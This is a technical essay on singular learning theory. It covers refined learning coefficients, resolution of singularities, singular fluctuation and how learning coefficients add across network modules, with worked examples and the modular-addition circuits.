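A table of refined coefficients can distinguish some losses that share the same λ, but unlike λ, it depends on the choice of coordinates. The losses x² and (x + y)² are the same up to a change of coordinates, but when only y varies, the coefficient is 0 for x² and 1/2 for (x + y)². A difference between two tables therefore proves only that the losses differ relative to the chosen division of the weights. Attention heads are a natural division because the architecture defines them, but a mechanism may be spread over several heads or occupy only part of one.

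A component's weight-refined coefficient can exceed the whole model's, so these coefficients also don't behave like shares of a total. Consider K = (x² + y² + z² − w)². If all four parameters move, we can take the expression in brackets as a coordinate s, so K = s² and λ = 1/2. If we freeze w at 0, the values of x, y and z with K < ε fill a ball of radius ε^(1/4), and λ rises to 3/4. If we freeze w at 0.01 instead, the optimal values form a small sphere, and λ is 1/2 again. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) gives examples in which rules that hold for the complex threshold fail for the real one, including the rules that would forbid this rise and fall.

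Different germs can still share the same values after refinement. For the four lines, the coefficient is 1/4 when both parameters move and 0 when only one does, for every t. More generally, a finite table of rational numbers can take only countably many values, so, like λ, it can't give every germ in a continuum a different label. But there are only countably many programs, so this argument doesn't rule out a table that identifies every program.

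Graziani's pair of networks for ((x² + y²)², (x² − y²)²) is a more relevant test, because the two networks compute the same function through different intermediate quantities. Each network has three layers of four weights. If we freeze two layers, no rescaling direction remains, and K curves upward in every direction of the third layer's weights. So λ = 2 for every layer of both networks, and a table with one row per layer is the same for both. This holds for any data distribution spread over the whole input plane. A table with rows for smaller groups of weights could differ between them, because some weights are zero in one network but not in the other.

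A match between two tables is stronger evidence that the networks are alike when the tables have more rows. But adding rows also makes a mismatch weaker evidence that the algorithms differ, because with enough rows even two networks that run the same algorithm are likely to differ somewhere. For instance, one may have a dead neuron where the other has a duplicate. To interpret a mismatch, researchers need to know how much the tables vary among networks known to share an algorithm.

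## Exact calculation: tangent cones, resolutions and other invariants

A table of learning coefficients gives more information than a single λ because it combines many measurements. Geometers can also get more information from one function at one point by using finer invariants, which they developed long before anyone applied them to learning. Such an invariant is relevant to the correspondence only if it is related to computation, and it is useful in practice only if it can be estimated from data.

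The functions x², x² − y³ and x² − y⁴ serve as examples. For each function f, a model with parameters x and y between −1 and 1 predicts f(x, y)·u from an input u, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is K = f², up to a constant factor.

### One tangent cone, three learning coefficients

The tangent cone of the curve f = 0 at the origin is what the curve looks like under extreme magnification. To find it, we keep only the terms of f with the lowest total degree, because the others shrink faster near the origin. For all three functions this leaves x², so the tangent cone is the line x = 0, counted twice.

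The curves themselves are quite different. The first is a line, the second has a cusp, and the third consists of two parabolas, x = y² and x = −y², that touch at the origin.

To find λ for the cusp, we substitute x = ε^(1/4)·s and y = ε^(1/6)·t. Both x² and y³ then contain a factor √ε, so the condition K ≤ ε becomes |s² − t³| ≤ 1. That region has an area of about 7.96, which we multiply by ε^(1/4 + 1/6) = ε^(5/12) to get the area in x and y. The region has two thin, infinite arms, and cutting them off at y = 1 reduces the area in x and y by about 4√ε.

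| f | Optimal set | Area where K ≤ ε | λ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | a line | 4ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0.126 |
| x² − y³ | a cusp | 7.96ε^(5/12) − 4ε^(1/2) | 5/12 | 0.021 |
| x² − y⁴ | two touching parabolas | 8.44ε^(3/8) − 4ε^(1/2) | 3/8 | 0.043 |

So the tangent cone does not determine λ. The converse also fails, since the losses x², x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y² all have λ = 1/2, but their tangent cones are a line, a point and a cross.

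### Resolving the cusp

The substitution above worked because the cusp has a convenient symmetry. The general method is resolution of singularities, which changes coordinates until K is a product of powers. Heisuke Hironaka proved that this is always possible for analytic functions. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, calls the theorem the foundation of singular learning theory. In the new coordinates u₁, …, u_d,

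K = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

and the prior volume has a density proportional to |u₁|^(h₁) · … · |u_d|^(h_d), up to a smooth positive factor. The exponents h come from the Jacobian, the factor by which the coordinate change stretches small volumes, and from any zeros of the prior. Each coordinate can then be treated separately, as in the one-parameter formula λ = (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ).

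The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of all directions through it. In the plane we can do this by writing x = ay, so that the new coordinate a is the ratio x/y. A point with y ≠ 0 has exactly one pair (a, y). The origin, however, becomes the whole line y = 0, with one point for each direction. Geometers call this line an exceptional divisor. (A second set of coordinates covers the direction along the x-axis, but for the cusp nothing new happens there.)

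The cusp takes three blow-ups:

1. With x = ay, f becomes y²(a² − y), and the Jacobian is y. The cusp has opened into the parabola y = a², but it touches the exceptional divisor y = 0 instead of crossing it cleanly.
2. With y = ab, f becomes a³b²(a − b), and the total Jacobian is a²b. Now three lines cross at one point: the two exceptional divisors and the curve a = b.
3. With b = ac, f becomes a⁶c²(1 − c), and the total Jacobian is a⁴c. The three lines now cross the newest exceptional divisor at three different points, so K is a product of powers near every point.

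The combined substitution is x = a³c and y = a²c, so x² − y³ = a⁶c²(1 − c). Squaring f doubles its orders of vanishing, which gives the orders for K.

| Curve | Order of K | Order of the Jacobian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exceptional divisor | 4 | 1 | 2/4 |
| Second exceptional divisor | 6 | 2 | 3/6 |
| Third exceptional divisor | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| The cusp curve itself | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

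The smallest ratio is 5/12, which agrees with the direct calculation. The touching parabolas need only two blow-ups. The second produces a divisor with orders 8 and 2, so λ = 3/8. The doubled line needs no blow-ups, since x⁴ is already a power, and its orders 4 and 0 give λ = 1/4.

The multiplicity m is the largest number of curves that all have the smallest ratio and meet at one point. Only one curve has the ratio 5/12, so m = 1. For x²y², both lines have ratio 1/2 and they cross, so m = 2. The value of m affects the free energy only through a log log n term, and log log n rises by 0.7 when n goes from a million examples to a trillion. The free energy also contains a random remainder of bounded size, so m is very unlikely to be identifiable from a single dataset.

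Watanabe notes that a function generally has more than one resolution. For example, we could blow up further points of the cusp to add exceptional divisors without changing λ or m. The list of divisors is therefore not an invariant, so we shouldn't expect each divisor in an arbitrary resolution to correspond to one piece of an algorithm.

The exponents h also show how much λ depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often recommend as objective, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so it vanishes at singularities. Watanabe states that λ is at least d/2 in a singular model with this prior. For example, if a model predicts w² and the truth is zero, then K is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4 under a uniform prior. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|, which makes h = 1 and raises λ to 1/2, the value for a regular model with one parameter.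 Changing the prior removes the preference for degenerate solutions without changing the loss landscape.

### Further poles and the Bernstein–Sato polynomial

The zeta function, the integral of K^z over the prior, has its largest pole at −λ. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) also lists the other poles, at −λ₂, −λ₃ and so on, each with its own order. Each of these can add a term to the volume law. For the cusp, the term −4ε^(1/2) comes from a pole at −1/2.

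The cusp's extra term comes from the smooth curve of other zero-loss points that leads away from the singular point. The loss x⁴ + y⁶ has the same λ and m as the cusp, but it is zero only at the origin, and the area where it is at most ε is exactly proportional to ε^(5/12).

The second term also makes λ hard to measure, because the exponents 5/12 and 1/2 are close. At ε = 0.01, the area for the cusp shrinks about as fast as ε^0.37, which a researcher could easily mistake for the 3/8 of the touching parabolas. The second term does not fall below 1% of the first until ε is below about 10⁻²⁰. In the free energy, the corresponding correction shrinks as n^(−1/12) and is still about a third of its initial size at a million examples. The random remainder does not shrink, so we cannot see the correction in the free energy of one dataset. In a small model whose K we know, we could instead find the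 second term by measuring the volume at many tolerances.

The Bernstein–Sato polynomial records where poles can occur. It is the polynomial b(z) of lowest degree for which some differential operator D, which may itself depend on z, satisfies

D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

For K = w², differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z + 2)(2z + 1)w^(2z), so b(z) = (z + 1)(z + 1/2) after we divide by 4. If we divide the equation by b(z) and integrate by parts, we can write the zeta function at z using an integral that involves K^(z+1), which converges further to the left. Repeating this extends the function to all z. Only the division by b(z) can create a pole, so every pole is either a root of b or a root minus a positive integer.

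A root of b may produce no pole for a particular prior. With a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, the zeta function of w² is 2/(2z + 1), which has a pole at −1/2 but none at −1. If w can only be positive and the prior density is proportional to 1 + w, there is also a pole at −1. For the cusp, the roots include −5/12, −1/2 and −7/12, and −7/12 produces a pole only when the prior density varies with y. So b contains information about K that may not appear in the posterior.

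### Newton polyhedra and paths

The Newton polygon gives λ for all three functions without any blow-ups. For the cusp, K = (x² − y³)² has the terms x⁴ and y⁶, so the polygon's edge runs from (4, 0) to (0, 6). The edge crosses the diagonal at (12/5, 12/5), and λ is the reciprocal, 5/12. But x⁴ + y⁶ has the same polygon, because the polygon depends on which terms occur and not on whether they can cancel.

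Murfet and Troiani define the many-dimensional version, the Newton polyhedron, for a Turing machine using the nonzero Taylor coefficients of H, their polynomial stand-in for K. Each coefficient is a weighted count of error patterns that change the program's answers, so the corners of the polyhedron show which misreadings together change those answers. If the diagonal enters the polyhedron at distance l, then λ ≤ 1/l. This gives their bound for programs with error correction, because correcting more errors moves the polyhedron away from the origin.

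In the search for an A, damaging patterns can't cancel, so λ equals 1/l. The earlier count of damaging patterns, which gave λ = 4 for detectA⁽⁰⁾, was in effect a calculation of l. For a neural network, the polyhedron generally gives only an upper bound on λ, because the weights can have either sign and the useful coordinates are unknown.

Jets and arcs are another way to describe the same geometry. An arc is a path through the solution, written as a power series in a time t, and a jet is an arc cut off after some power of t. Suppose we require x(t) to start at t³ and y(t) at t². Then five coefficients must be zero, those of 1, t and t² in x and those of 1 and t in y. Along such an arc, K typically starts at t¹², and dividing 5 by 12 gives λ.

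| First power in x(t) | First power in y(t) | Coefficients forced to zero | First power in K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 2 | t⁴ | 2/4 |
| t² | t | 3 | t⁶ | 3/6 |
| t³ | t² | 5 | t¹² | 5/12 |

The ratios match those of the three exceptional divisors because each divisor corresponds to one family of paths. Mircea Mustață proved in 2002 that the complex version of λ is always the smallest ratio of this kind, if we count all conditions on jets, not only those on starting powers.

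This description may be the easiest to connect with algorithms, since a path in parameter space is a coordinated change to a computation. Murfet and Troiani suggest that finer information about a program comes from the coordinated changes that do not affect its output probabilities up to some order in a small parameter, which is essentially information about jets. So far they have worked out such changes only to second order, for detectA⁽⁰⁾. Higher orders might show more of a program's structure, but this is still only a hope.

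### Tangent cones in hypothesis tests

Tangent cones have an exact statistical meaning in the somewhat different setting of likelihood-ratio tests. These tests compare the best fit a hypothesis allows with the best fit in a larger model, using twice the difference in log-likelihood as the test statistic. Drton (2009), in *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities*, considers hypotheses defined by polynomial equations and inequalities within a regular model, and shows that the tangent cone at the true parameter determines the statistic's limiting distribution.

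In the simplest case, the data are points in the plane with independent standard normal noise around an unknown mean, and the hypothesis is that the mean lies on some curve. The statistic is n times the squared distance from the sample mean to the curve. The sample mean is typically about 1/√n from the true mean. If we magnify the picture by √n, this error stays about the same size as n grows, while the curve looks more and more like its tangent cone at the true mean.

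Here the tangent cone is the set of directions from which points of the hypothesis can approach the true parameter. For the cusp x² = y³ it is only half of the line x = 0, because y can't be negative. Drton works out the limits for this cusp and for a curve that crosses itself at right angles:

| True mean | Limiting distribution of the statistic | Average | Chance that a nominal 5% test rejects |
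|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth point | chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom | 1 | 5% |
| Crossing | smaller of two independent such variables | 0.36 | 0.25% |
| Cusp | equal mixture of 1 and 2 degrees of freedom | 1.5 | about 10% |

The last column assumes the researcher uses 3.84, the usual threshold for a smooth point. At the cusp, noise pushes the sample mean towards the side with no curve half the time, and the nearest point on the curve is then the tip.

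Unlike λ, the test detects this crossing, because it uses the best fit over the whole curve. Graziani proved for polynomial networks that no invariant of the germ at one parameter setting can reveal such a crossing. The test can't distinguish a point where two parabolas touch from a smooth point, because the tangent cone there is a full line and the limiting distribution is the same.

In one of Drton's examples, the pieces of the tangent cone correspond to different explanations of why a hypothesis holds. Three quantities have a joint normal distribution, and the hypothesis is that the first two are independent, both unconditionally and given the third. This holds if the first two have zero covariance and at least one of them also has zero covariance with the third. If both do, the tangent cone is the union of two linear spaces, one for each explanation, and the limiting average of the statistic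 falls from 2 to about 1.36. A researcher could in principle detect that both explanations hold from how well the hypothesis fits many datasets.

The equivalent for a neural network would be a tangent cone of the neuromanifold, the set of functions the network can express. Observing its effect would require finding the best possible fit to each of many fresh datasets, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find even one. Drton also warns that near a singular point, but not at it, the limiting distribution may be accurate only for very large samples.

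### The posterior on the resolved space

Resolution also gives the limiting behaviour of the posterior. This behaviour is hard to derive because the training loss Lₙ fluctuates around its average L, and at a degenerate point we can't treat the fluctuation as a small correction to a quadratic bowl.

Even the bowl K = x² + y² illustrates the idea. The noise in n times the training loss is proportional to √n(xξ₁ + yξ₂), where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are standard normal variables. Dividing by √n and by √K, the distance from the origin, gives noise proportional to ξ₁cos θ + ξ₂sin θ. This depends on the direction θ, so it has no single value at the origin. A blow-up replaces the origin with a separate point for each direction, which makes the rescaled noise a well-defined smooth function.

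Watanabe's theory does the same for any singularity that a resolution can handle. If we write K = M(u)², where M is a product of powers of the new coordinates, then

n(Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀)) = nM(u)² − √n · M(u) · ξₙ(u)

where ξₙ(u) approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. The noise and the average loss are of similar size where M is about 1/√n, and most of the posterior is there. This formula also gives the limiting distribution of the bounded remainder in the free energy. In a regular model, as Levine notes, that limit is a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. In a singular model it is generally a more complicated function of the Gaussian process on the resolved space.

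### Singular fluctuation

Alongside λ, Watanabe found a second number that determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts. This number, the singular fluctuation ν, measures how much the log-probability of each training example varies across the posterior. To calculate it, we add up the variances for all the examples, halve the total, and average over datasets as n grows. For instance, when a model estimates the mean of normal data, the variances add up to about 1, so ν = 1/2.

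Relative to the true distribution, the learner's average error is

- λ/n on new data,
- (λ − 2ν)/n on the training data.

The gap between the two is therefore 2ν/n. In a regular model that can represent the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, but in singular models they generally differ.

We can calculate ν for small examples with two independent inputs, u₁ and u₂, each with mean zero and unit variance. The target is zero plus standard normal noise.

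| Prediction | K, up to a factor | λ | m | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·u₁ | x² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x²·u₁ + y²·u₂ | x⁴ + y⁴ | 1/2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| x·y·u₁ | x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| (x² + y²)·u₁ | (x² + y²)² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| (x² − y²)·u₁ + 2xy·u₂ | (x² + y²)² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.70 |

The first three are the losses that λ could not tell apart. The line and the point also share m, but ν separates them.

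The last two rows are more surprising because the two models have the same K, and therefore the same germ and all other invariants of K, but their values of ν differ by a factor of more than three. The first model can only raise the coefficient of u₁ above zero, so it can fit the noise in only one direction. The second can move the coefficients of u₁ and u₂ in any direction, so it fits the noise in the training data more closely. Their errors on new data are equal to leading order.

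So ν depends not only on the shape of K but also on how the model's predictions change on individual examples, which K averages out. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometrical meaning of ν as still unknown, and these examples show that K alone can't supply it. They also show that data can reveal a difference between computations that is absent from the excess loss. They don't refute the claim that structure supervenes on geometry, since that claim compares solutions within one model.

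One can measure ν without knowing the true distribution. Watanabe used ν to build WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, which adds the posterior variances to the training loss to estimate the loss on new data. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) relates WAIC to WBIC, which estimates the free energy.

The estimates are noisy. In Watanabe's experiment on models of increasing size, the theoretical error for a model of size four was 0.030, and the average measured error was 0.031. The WAIC estimate averaged 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.008 across datasets. This standard deviation is four times the predicted difference in error between models of size four and five.

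### Which of these have a computational meaning?

Apart from λ, the Newton polyhedron is the invariant with the clearest computational meaning, though only for noisy programs. The exceptional divisors may have the next clearest. Murfet and Troiani show that if two functions are comparable, their ratio becomes a smooth function without zeros on a resolution, so both have the same order along every divisor. Any conclusion about these orders drawn from the error patterns in H therefore also holds for K.

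The same argument does not work for the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. The losses x⁴ + y⁴ and (x² + y²)² are comparable, but −3/4 is a root of the polynomial for the first and not for the second. So even if someone found a computational meaning for the roots for H, it would not automatically apply to the roots for K. No computational meaning is known for the further poles or for ν either, although ν has a clear statistical meaning.

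Exact calculation is also out of reach for large networks. A blow-up of one point in d dimensions needs d sets of coordinates, and each may need further blow-ups. Watanabe lists neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models among the families whose λ is known, but researchers had to develop a resolution procedure for each family. The tangent cone needs only the lowest-degree terms of K, but in a network with a million parameters, the second-degree part has about 5 × 10¹¹ coefficients and the fourth-degree part has about 4 × 10²². We also don't know K itself, because it is an average over a distribution that we only have samples from.

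Researchers can estimate averages over samples near a solution. They could also record the loss on each training example during the walk that Lau and colleagues use to estimate the LLC, and the variances of those losses would give a local version of ν at the walk's temperature. Researchers can also check how fast the loss grows along a few chosen directions, as they have done for quartic terms in the Pythia language models. The multiplicity, the further poles and the Bernstein–Sato polynomial depend on limits that such samples don't reach.

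Levine has posed an open problem about a network that is small but still hard to analyse exactly. The network has 135 weights and adds numbers modulo 5 using nine hidden neurons that square their inputs. Some of its exact solutions use a single frequency in each neuron, much like the clock algorithm. The problem is to prove or refute that, in a ball around such a solution, every exact solution with the smallest LLC also uses a single frequency in each neuron, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. A proof would connect the learning coefficient to a mechanism that people can read from the weights. But three successive blow-ups of points in this parameter space could require about 2.5 million sets of coordinates, so any practical solution would have to exploit the symmetries of the task.

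## Independent submodules and when learning coefficients add

We can't calculate the learning coefficient of a large network exactly, but the network may consist of smaller parts. If the coefficient of the whole followed from the coefficients of the parts, we could study one part at a time. We could also look for the parts by checking which groups of weights have coefficients that sum to the coefficient of the whole. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed a search for modules based on a related idea, that degeneracies in separate modules don't interfere with each other.

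### The sum rule and the product rule

Suppose the parameters fall into two blocks, w₁ and w₂, which are independent under the prior, and K(w₁, w₂) = K₁(w₁) + K₂(w₂). Leaving out sampling noise, the posterior weight near a solution is the integral Z(n) of exp(−nK) over the prior. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral factorises:

Z(n) = Z₁(n) · Z₂(n)

By the volume law, each factor is proportional to n^(−λᵢ) · (log n)^(mᵢ−1). Multiplying the factors adds the exponents, so

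λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

If K = K₁(w₁) · K₂(w₂) instead, the zeta function factorises: ζ(z) = ζ₁(z) · ζ₂(z). Its largest pole is the larger of −λ₁ and −λ₂, so λ = min(λ₁, λ₂). The other factor can't cancel this pole because it is a convergent, positive integral there. If λ₁ = λ₂, the poles coincide and m = m₁ + m₂. Otherwise, m is the multiplicity of the factor with the smaller coefficient. Lin (2010) proves both rules this way in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

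The functions x² and y² each have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so the rules give the known values for the bowl x² + y² and the cross x²y².

The learning coefficients of two independent parts add if both parts have to work, because the loss is then a sum, which is zero only when both terms are zero. If either part is enough, the loss is a product, which is zero when either factor is, and its learning coefficient is the smaller of the two.

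Suzuki and colleagues use a more flexible version of the sum rule, which only requires K to be comparable to a sum over separate blocks. They apply it to a test with M questions and one respondent, who has an even chance of answering each question correctly. At the most degenerate solution, the loss is comparable to a sum of M crosses, a₁²b₁² + … + a_M²b_M². Each cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the whole test has λ = M/2 and m = M + 1.

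### When a network's loss splits

Suppose a network computes two outputs, y₁ and y₂, with separate parameters, and assigns the pair probability p₁(y₁|x, w₁) · p₂(y₂|x, w₂). The loss is the average negative log probability, so L = L₁ + L₂. Since we can minimise each term separately, K = K₁ + K₂ exactly. This holds even if both parts read the same inputs, the true outputs are correlated, or the network can't represent the true distribution.

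The parts of a real network more often add their results into one output. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors that the two parts introduce when we move their parameters away from the solution. With squared error,

K = average of (e₁ + e₂)² = K₁ + K₂ + 2 · average of e₁e₂.

The last term vanishes if the errors are uncorrelated, but the sum rule doesn't require this. It is enough that the errors are never nearly opposite. To make this precise, suppose that for some c < 1, the average of e₁e₂ is never below −c√(K₁K₂) near the solution. Since 2√(K₁K₂) ≤ K₁ + K₂, we have

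(1 − c)(K₁ + K₂) ≤ K ≤ 2(K₁ + K₂).

So K is comparable to K₁ + K₂, and the coefficients add.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is always zero, and the inputs have unit variance and correlation 0.99. Then K = 1.99s² + 0.01t², where s = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and t = (w₁ − w₂)/√2. The loss curves in both directions, so λ = 1, as the sum rule predicts. But if the weights lie between −1 and 1, the t² term never exceeds 0.02, so at tolerances well above 0.02 the loss looks like that of a model with λ = 1/2. If the correlation were exactly 1, λ would be 1/2.

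The upper bound K ≤ 2(K₁ + K₂) holds even when the errors can cancel, so with squared error on a summed output, λ is never more than λ₁ + λ₂. In the two-neuron tanh network, each neuron has a coefficient of 1 when we freeze the other. The joint λ is 2 when both neurons are needed, but only 5/4 when they are duplicates, because duplicates can undo each other's changes. Partial cancellation could also explain why the joint estimate for one group of eight attention heads is 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, though an estimation error of that size would be unsurprising.

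### What breaks the rule

The sum rule first requires that the parts have separate parameters. In the test model of Suzuki and colleagues, suppose that five respondents are equally able and that their answers depend on ability. A test with one question has λ = 2.5. Ten such tests, each with its own ability parameters, would have a total λ of 25, but one test with ten questions has λ = 7 because the questions share ability parameters.

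Sharing parameters can also raise λ above the sum. Suppose a model has two outputs that should both be zero, and their losses are

K₁ = w² and K₂ = (w − x₁² − … − x_q²)².

Each loss has λ = 1/2, because we can take the expression in brackets as a single coordinate. Both losses are small exactly when w and x₁² + … + x_q² are both small. So K₁ + K₂ is comparable to w² + (x₁² + … + x_q²)² and has λ = 1/2 + q/4.

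| Number of extra parameters q | λ₁ + λ₂ | Actual λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5/4 |

Learning coefficients can fail to add in serial composition, where one part feeds the next, because the second part can often undo a change in the first. Suppose two layers have invertible 3 × 3 weight matrices and no biases, and the data cover all directions. Each layer has λ = 4.5 when the other is frozen, so the sum is 9. With no nonlinearity between the layers, we can multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the output. This gives nine free directions and a joint λ of 4.5. With ReLU neurons between the layers, we can typically only rescale each of the three neurons, which gives three free directions and a joint λ of 7.5.

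Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that linear steps between layers "do not cost anything" in effective parameters. For deep linear networks, *From Global to Local* (2025) gives a way to calculate the LLC at any solution from its rank pattern, the ranks of all the products of consecutive layers. These ranks depend on how the layers interact, so we can't calculate them from each layer alone.

Backup parts follow the product rule, which makes them easy to miss. For the loss x²y², the separate learning coefficients of x and y are both zero at the origin, so a researcher who measured one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

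Finally, a symmetry can mix two parts. If two attention heads in the same layer always attend to the same positions, part of one head's contribution can move to the other without changing the network's output. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, this gives 2d² extra free directions for a pair of heads of dimension d, or 8,192 when d = 64, provided their value matrices have full rank. If each direction removes one squared term from the loss, the joint coefficient is 4,096 less than the sum of the two heads' coefficients.

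### Does additivity show modularity?

At a nondegenerate, bowl-shaped minimum, the learning coefficients add however we divide the weights. For example, when K = x² + xy + y², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 if we freeze the other, and together they have λ = 1, even though the best value of x depends on y. Additivity is therefore evidence of separate modules only if the parts are degenerate enough that their coefficients could have failed to add.

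Additivity isn't conclusive evidence of independence for degenerate losses either. In the example with a shared parameter w and q = 2, the coefficients add exactly, even though no smooth change of coordinates can give the two outputs separate parameters. If the parameters were separate, the surfaces where each loss is zero would cross at an angle, but w = 0 and w = x₁² + x₂² meet only at the origin, where they are tangent.

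A network can also have independent parts that its original weights hide. Suppose its two outputs are (u + v)²·x₁ and (u − v)·x₂, both should be zero, and the inputs have unit variance. Then

K = (u + v)⁴ + (u − v)².

The loss (u + v)⁴ + (u − v)² has a learning coefficient λ of 3/4. If we freeze either weight at zero, the other has a coefficient of 1/2, so adding the coefficients of u and v gives 1, which is too high. In the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v, the loss is s⁴ + t², and the coefficients of s and t, 1/4 and 1/2, do add up to λ. The independent parts are therefore s and t, each of which depends on both original weights.

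Similarly, when the test model has equally able respondents and questions that depend on ability, the loss splits after Suzuki and colleagues replace each question's difficulty b with the product ab, measured from its true value, where a is the question's sensitivity. It doesn't split in the original coordinates a and b. The coordinates in one of the new blocks describe how hard each question is for the first respondent, and those in the other describe how the respondents differ in ability.

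If a researcher could choose any coordinates that make the learning coefficients add, a bowl-shaped minimum would split in infinitely many ways. In Murfet and Troiani's programs, zero blocks in the Hessian were good evidence of separate branches partly because each coordinate had a fixed meaning.

Comparing datasets doesn't require dividing up the weights beforehand, so it is less sensitive to the choice of coordinates. Suppose one task has the loss K₁, another has the loss K₂, and a mixed dataset has the average of the two. If both losses are smooth sums of squares and the tasks depend on independent directions in parameter space, the learning coefficient on the mixture is the sum of the coefficients on the tasks. But the coefficients also add in the example with q = 2, treating each output as a task, even though those tasks aren't independent. Finding that the coefficients add would therefore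 support modularity but not prove it.

### Are modular networks more degenerate?

Bushnaq and colleagues work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the algorithms in trained networks. They replace the usual loss with a "behavioural loss" that compares a network's outputs with those of the original trained network rather than with the correct answers, so the trained parameters are always a minimum. They also measure the learning coefficient at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero, and call twice that coefficient the effective parameter count.

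Bushnaq and colleagues begin with two modules that have separate inputs and outputs. If all connections between the modules are fixed at zero, the behavioural loss is the sum of a term for each module, and the free directions in one module remain free whatever we do in the other. If some activations in the first module affect the second, a change inside the first is guaranteed not to interfere with the second only if it leaves those activations unchanged. They add this requirement to the first module's loss as a penalty, which can only raise its learning coefficient. With the connections fixed, the total coefficient is the first module's coefficient, including the effect of the penalty, plus the second module's own.

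Bushnaq and colleagues also estimate how the strength of a connection affects the number of free directions. A connection of weight w affects the squared error in proportion to w², so at tolerance ε a weight below √ε hardly matters. Above √ε, the number of free directions lost grows roughly with log(w/√ε). At ε = 10⁻⁶, √ε is 0.001, so two independent connections of weight 0.01, each ten times √ε, together count as much as one connection of weight 0.1, which is a hundred times √ε. They suggest finding modules by dividing a network in the way that minimizes the sum of these logarithms over the connections between modules. They describe the formula as a rough starting guess, because the constraints are rarely independent.

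The main gap in the argument is that training can change the connections too. For example, a single linear layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, and if the inputs are independent, changing any weight raises the loss. So λ = 2 whether the target keeps the two channels separate or mixes them. Fixing the two cross-connections at zero lowers λ to 1, but if training can change them, λ doesn't favor the modular target. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover freely varying connections, so they can't conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower counts. They say they know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have a compensating advantage. Duplicate neurons suggest one possibility, since parts that can undo each other's changes have a lower joint coefficient than independent parts.

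Their results on sparse interaction are firmer. Some degeneracy in a ReLU network comes from activations that are linearly dependent or from neurons that switch on for exactly the same data. For each effective parameter lost in these ways, they construct a representation of the network in which at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers no longer interacts. This links degeneracy to sparser interactions, but the missing interactions needn't separate the network into modules.

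A follow-up paper tested a practical version of this idea, a change of basis for each layer's activations. This method produced sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models, but was much less useful for large language models.

Two later methods look for degeneracy on subsets of the data, and neither relies on the sum rule. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) breaks a network's parameters into components that can be removed on some inputs without harm. It describes these components as degenerate directions over a subset of the data, and finds the subsets automatically. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a model has extra degeneracies on any subset of its training data. Looking at subsets avoids one weakness of a single coefficient, because a module that is essential overall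 can be completely flat on inputs that don't use it.

### Several circuits for modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition provide a test of the rules because they often learn several circuits that perform the same task at different frequencies. The learning coefficient should grow with the number of circuits if the network needs all of them, and stay the same if any one is enough.

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the coefficient during a hackathon, using the sampling method of Lau and colleagues. With the largest prime they used, p = 53, different training runs produced between four and seven circuits, but the estimates were all within about 10% of each other. Under the sum rule, going from four equal circuits to seven would have raised the coefficient by 75%.

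The estimates did depend on p, growing almost linearly, at about 8p, for networks that generalised. Panickssery and Vaintrob's theoretical value for a single circuit is 4p. For networks that memorised a random operation, the estimates grew roughly as p², and up to p = 25 they were almost equal to the number of memorised examples, apart from a constant offset. So the estimates could be used to tell networks that generalised from networks that memorised, but barely to tell four circuits from seven.

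Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that the loss stays low as long as at least k of the c circuits work. Their idealised loss multiplies the errors within each group of c − k + 1 circuits and adds up the products. It is zero exactly when at least k circuits work. They propose that k = 2 might explain why they measured 8p instead of 4p.

Whether it does depends on where we measure. If exactly two circuits work, both are necessary, and the sum rule gives 8p. But in the trained network all c circuits work, and many sets of solutions meet there. Suppose the circuits have separate parameters and each has coefficient μ. We can allow each circuit an error of up to about ε^α. A product of c − k + 1 such errors is below ε if α = 1/(c − k + 1), and the c circuits together then restrict the volume to ε^(cμα). By symmetry, no unequal choice of exponents leaves more volume, so

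λ = cμ/(c − k + 1).

This is μ when k = 1 and cμ when k = c, in agreement with the product and sum rules. The smallest case in between is x²y² + y²z² + z²x², where c = 3, k = 2 and μ = 1/2. Its coefficient is 3/4 at the origin but 1 elsewhere on the axes. With μ = 4p, the formula gives:

| Circuits | Any one is enough | Any two are enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4p | 5.3p | 16p |
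| 7 | 4p | 4.7p | 28p |

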